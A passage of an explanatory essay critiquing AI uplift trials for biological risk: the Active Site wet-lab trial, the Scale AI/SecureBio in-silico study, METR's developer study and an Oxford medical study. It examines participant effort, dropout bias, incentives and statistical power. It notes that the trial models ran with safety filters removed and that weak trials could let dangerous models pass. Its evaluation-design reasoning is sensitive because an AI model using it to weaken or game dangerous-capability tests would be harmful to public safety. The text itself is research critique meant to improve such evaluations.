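This closely matches the formula for people who never try. The people removed had rarely succeeded in either group, so removing them increased the difference in success rates but hardly changed the ratio. The result crossed the usual 5% significance threshold, although the estimated relative benefit of AI did not grow much.

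The 17.2-point difference may not be the effect on people who make an effort. People decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in, so the exclusions can bias the comparison, as a late attention check can, even though the two groups lost almost equal numbers. If all 12 people removed from the internet-only group would have succeeded had they stayed, and nobody else's result had changed, the difference would have been almost zero. If instead all 13 people removed from the AI group would have succeeded, it would have been 28 points. Both cases are extreme, but they show how much the result depends on who left.

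The per-protocol rule is also a weak check on AI use. To count as engaged, a participant needed only one recorded interaction, such as a web search or a chatbot query, so someone could attend every session without using the chatbot and still be included in the analysis.

A better correction for people who use the wrong tools is to divide the intention-to-treat difference by 1 − *h* − *k*. Statisticians call the result the complier-average causal effect, the effect among people whose AI use depends on their group. Two of the 77 people in the AI group never used AI, and four of the 76 in the other group admitted using it, so the difference becomes 13.6/0.92, or about 15 points. This correction keeps the randomised groups intact, but it assumes that being in the AI group affects success only through using AI. It also treats someone who sent a few prompts the same as a serious user.

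Neither P value is strong evidence. Both come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. Growing cells was also one of several secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust the P values for testing more than one outcome.

Partial progress gives somewhat better evidence that AI helped. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. AI users were also more likely to start tasks, so some of their lead may reflect willingness to try. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.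 A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but a large benefit on the whole sequence remains possible.

### A large effect on computer-based tasks

The trial by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold.

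The trial had 57 participants. Ten people without science degrees answered written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, were each in one condition and usually completed one long task. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

Participants earned $28 or $50 an hour. Most of those answering the written questions were staff who worked in person and got no bonus for good results, which the researchers cite as a reason to think they didn't cheat. But without a bonus, they also had little reason to work hard for a right answer, particularly if they didn't have AI. Participants could end a task early if they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint, so those without AI might have given up sooner.

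Participants without AI scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where people must select every correct statement. Someone ticking statements at random would score about 6% on questions with four statements and far less on questions with ten. A participant who worked hard could therefore get almost the same score as one who gave up, so the scores don't show whether participants tried.

Still, low effort is a poor explanation for the whole effect. If AI made no difference to people who tried, and everyone with AI tried, about 70% of the work without AI would have had to be worthless for accuracy to be 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ten people who alternated between working with and without AI would have had to stop trying whenever they lost access to it. Even if half of the work without AI was worthless, AI would still have raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.7.

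The researchers also show results for the top half of performers in each group. This selects for ability and luck as well as effort, and it exaggerates differences between groups. If 30% of one group and 15% of another succeed on a single task, each group's top half contains all of its successes, so the success rates become 60% and 30%. The difference doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points with no change in anyone's performance.

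Models working alone often outscored the people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. A participant who pasted in each question and copied the answer might have done better than one who thought about it, so low effort could have increased the measured uplift. But 83% of participants tried to verify the models' output, and they may have rejected correct answers after checking carefully.

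Effort also complicates the comparison with experts. Novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts without it, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. Experts given the same time might have closed the gap.

One task, a long virology design problem, showed no uplift. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, so neither had to find it. This suggests that the choice of task can matter as much as the participants' motivation. The choice of task may also help explain why the two trials differ, because a chatbot can fully answer a written question but cannot do lab work such as handling cells.

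### Software developers and patients

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem when it studied software developers. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In a larger follow-up, many developers were reluctant to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the study's design.

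Randomisation cannot correct for developers withholding tasks, because they choose which tasks to submit before those tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest. If the tasks are equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only about 17%. This bias can arise even when developers work as hard as they can on every task they submit.

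Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of invented medical cases and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources of their choice.

Participants with no real symptoms have less reason to read carefully than worried patients do. But that applies to both groups, so carelessness could explain the whole result only if it was more common among the chatbot users, perhaps because they relied on a short exchange instead of searching for themselves. The conversations also showed that people left out important symptoms and didn't always use the correct suggestions they received, which real patients could easily do too.

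### Incentives, adherence and reporting

The best incentive depends on whom the participants represent. If a trial is about ordinary users, hourly pay may reproduce their moderate motivation. If it is about someone determined to cause harm, I think a substantial bonus for success makes more sense. The bonus should be the same for the group with AI access and the comparison group, and should reward partial progress if few people are likely to finish. It will also tempt the comparison group to use AI secretly, so the trial will need better monitoring.

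Researchers could randomise the bonus as well as access to AI. Comparing the effect of AI with and without the bonus would show directly whether motivation changes uplift, but detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) offers 33 guidelines, none of which covers how to pay participants. Its advice on adherence is to restrict access with technical controls and track use through logs or screen recordings. It also advises researchers to define in advance what counts as AI use, such as use on over 80% of tasks. It recommends using intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with the complier-average effect as a check, and reporting whether adherence differed between groups.

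To measure effort, it suggests recording active and idle time, the number of queries and revisions, and answers to attention checks. It also recommends reporting results both with and without adjusting for time. But if AI helps people succeed partly by letting them finish sooner, comparing only people who spent equal time will remove some of the real effect. Time spent is more useful for checking whether one group gave up than for correcting the main result.

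Under another guideline, researchers should list plausible failures before the trial, including participants not adopting the AI or putting in less effort, and decide how to detect each one. Otherwise, a null result could mean that the AI didn't help, that participants didn't use it or that they didn't try. The framework is new, and its developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

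*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. It mainly covers benchmarks and gives only provisional advice on uplift trials. To meet the minimum standard, a report that compares a model with people must state how much time those people had and what resources they could use. To comply fully, it must also describe their incentives, the average time they spent and any problems with motivation. A developer can therefore meet the minimum without reporting whether the people had any incentive to make an effort.

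McCaslin and colleagues recommend that uplift trials report participants' previous experience with AI, any training they received, which models they could use, and whether safeguards were active. They also suggest training both groups, because training only the AI group may teach it some biology as well and inflate the measured uplift. The experts they interviewed often saw participants use AI less than expected. Some also saw participants rely on AI so much that they neglected the rest of the internet.

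The most useful numbers for judging a trial are the success rates for everyone randomised, the number of dropouts in each group and their results, and AI use in both groups. An easy task near the end, which almost anyone still trying could complete, would also measure late effort. Active Site's easiest task came at the beginning, so it could show only that most people were trying at the start.

### When a null result becomes a safety claim

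When participants make little effort, an uplift trial is more likely to produce a false null, meaning that it misses a real effect. In ordinary research this delays a discovery, but in a safety test it may lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A developer who wants to release a model has little commercial reason to correct the low effort.

Suppose half of the models a company tests double a novice's odds of success, and the other half give no help. A trial with 36% power will miss 64% of the dangerous models, and about 95% of the harmless ones will also show no significant effect. About 40% of the models that pass will therefore be dangerous, compared with about 10% if the trial has 90% power.

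The 2026 principles recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead the field. In a safety test, however, a false positive is less harmful than a missed danger, and the stricter threshold makes missed dangers more likely. A trial with 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05 has only about 50% power at 0.005, so a developer who follows this advice when analysing a small trial could miss a real danger about half the time.

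A safer approach is to decide in advance how much uplift would be unacceptable, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. The principles mention this approach, called equivalence testing, for use when researchers expect little or no effect. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the difference on the main outcome runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, which excludes the 15-point uplift that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. However, the interval for the risk ratio reaches 2.62, so it does not exclude a doubling.

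Low effort affects the difference and the ratio differently. If half of each group had stopped trying, the upper limit on the difference among people who kept going would be about 14 points instead of 6.9, while the upper limit on the ratio would stay at 2.62. A company that reports only the difference could therefore make a model look safer by recruiting people who don't care.

In a post for METR, one of the trial's researchers says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. This was reasonable, since the trial contradicted predictions of large uplift from mid-2025 models. But the researcher warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world and should not replace other safety tests. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and a null result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the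 next.

### Paid novices and motivated attackers

Paid novices lose very little if they fail, while an attacker may be willing to work on the same problem for months. Active Site's participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions and could not study the tasks at home, message anyone or ask questions on a forum. An attacker could do all of this and would have more time to learn how to get good answers from a chatbot.

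Other conditions made success easier for the participants than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials in secret. The researchers split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

More motivation would probably raise success rates, but it could change uplift in either direction. Suppose paid novices succeed 5% of the time without AI and 10% with it. If determined people are four times as likely to succeed in both cases, their rates are 20% and 40%, so the ratio is still 2 but the difference rises from 5 to 20 percentage points. If determined people instead succeed 80% of the time without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. If only determined people learn to use AI well, both the ratio and the difference could be larger than among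 paid novices.

Averages can also mislead, because a single success could be catastrophic. Results from the most capable and persistent participants may be more informative about that danger than typical results, but researchers need to identify these participants before the trial. Choosing them afterwards by attendance or score brings back the problems with the per-protocol and top-half results. The 2026 principles recommend measuring motivation and confidence before randomisation, which would let researchers estimate uplift separately for the most motivated participants. Active Site ran its baseline surveys in the fifth session, when participants already knew whether they had AI.
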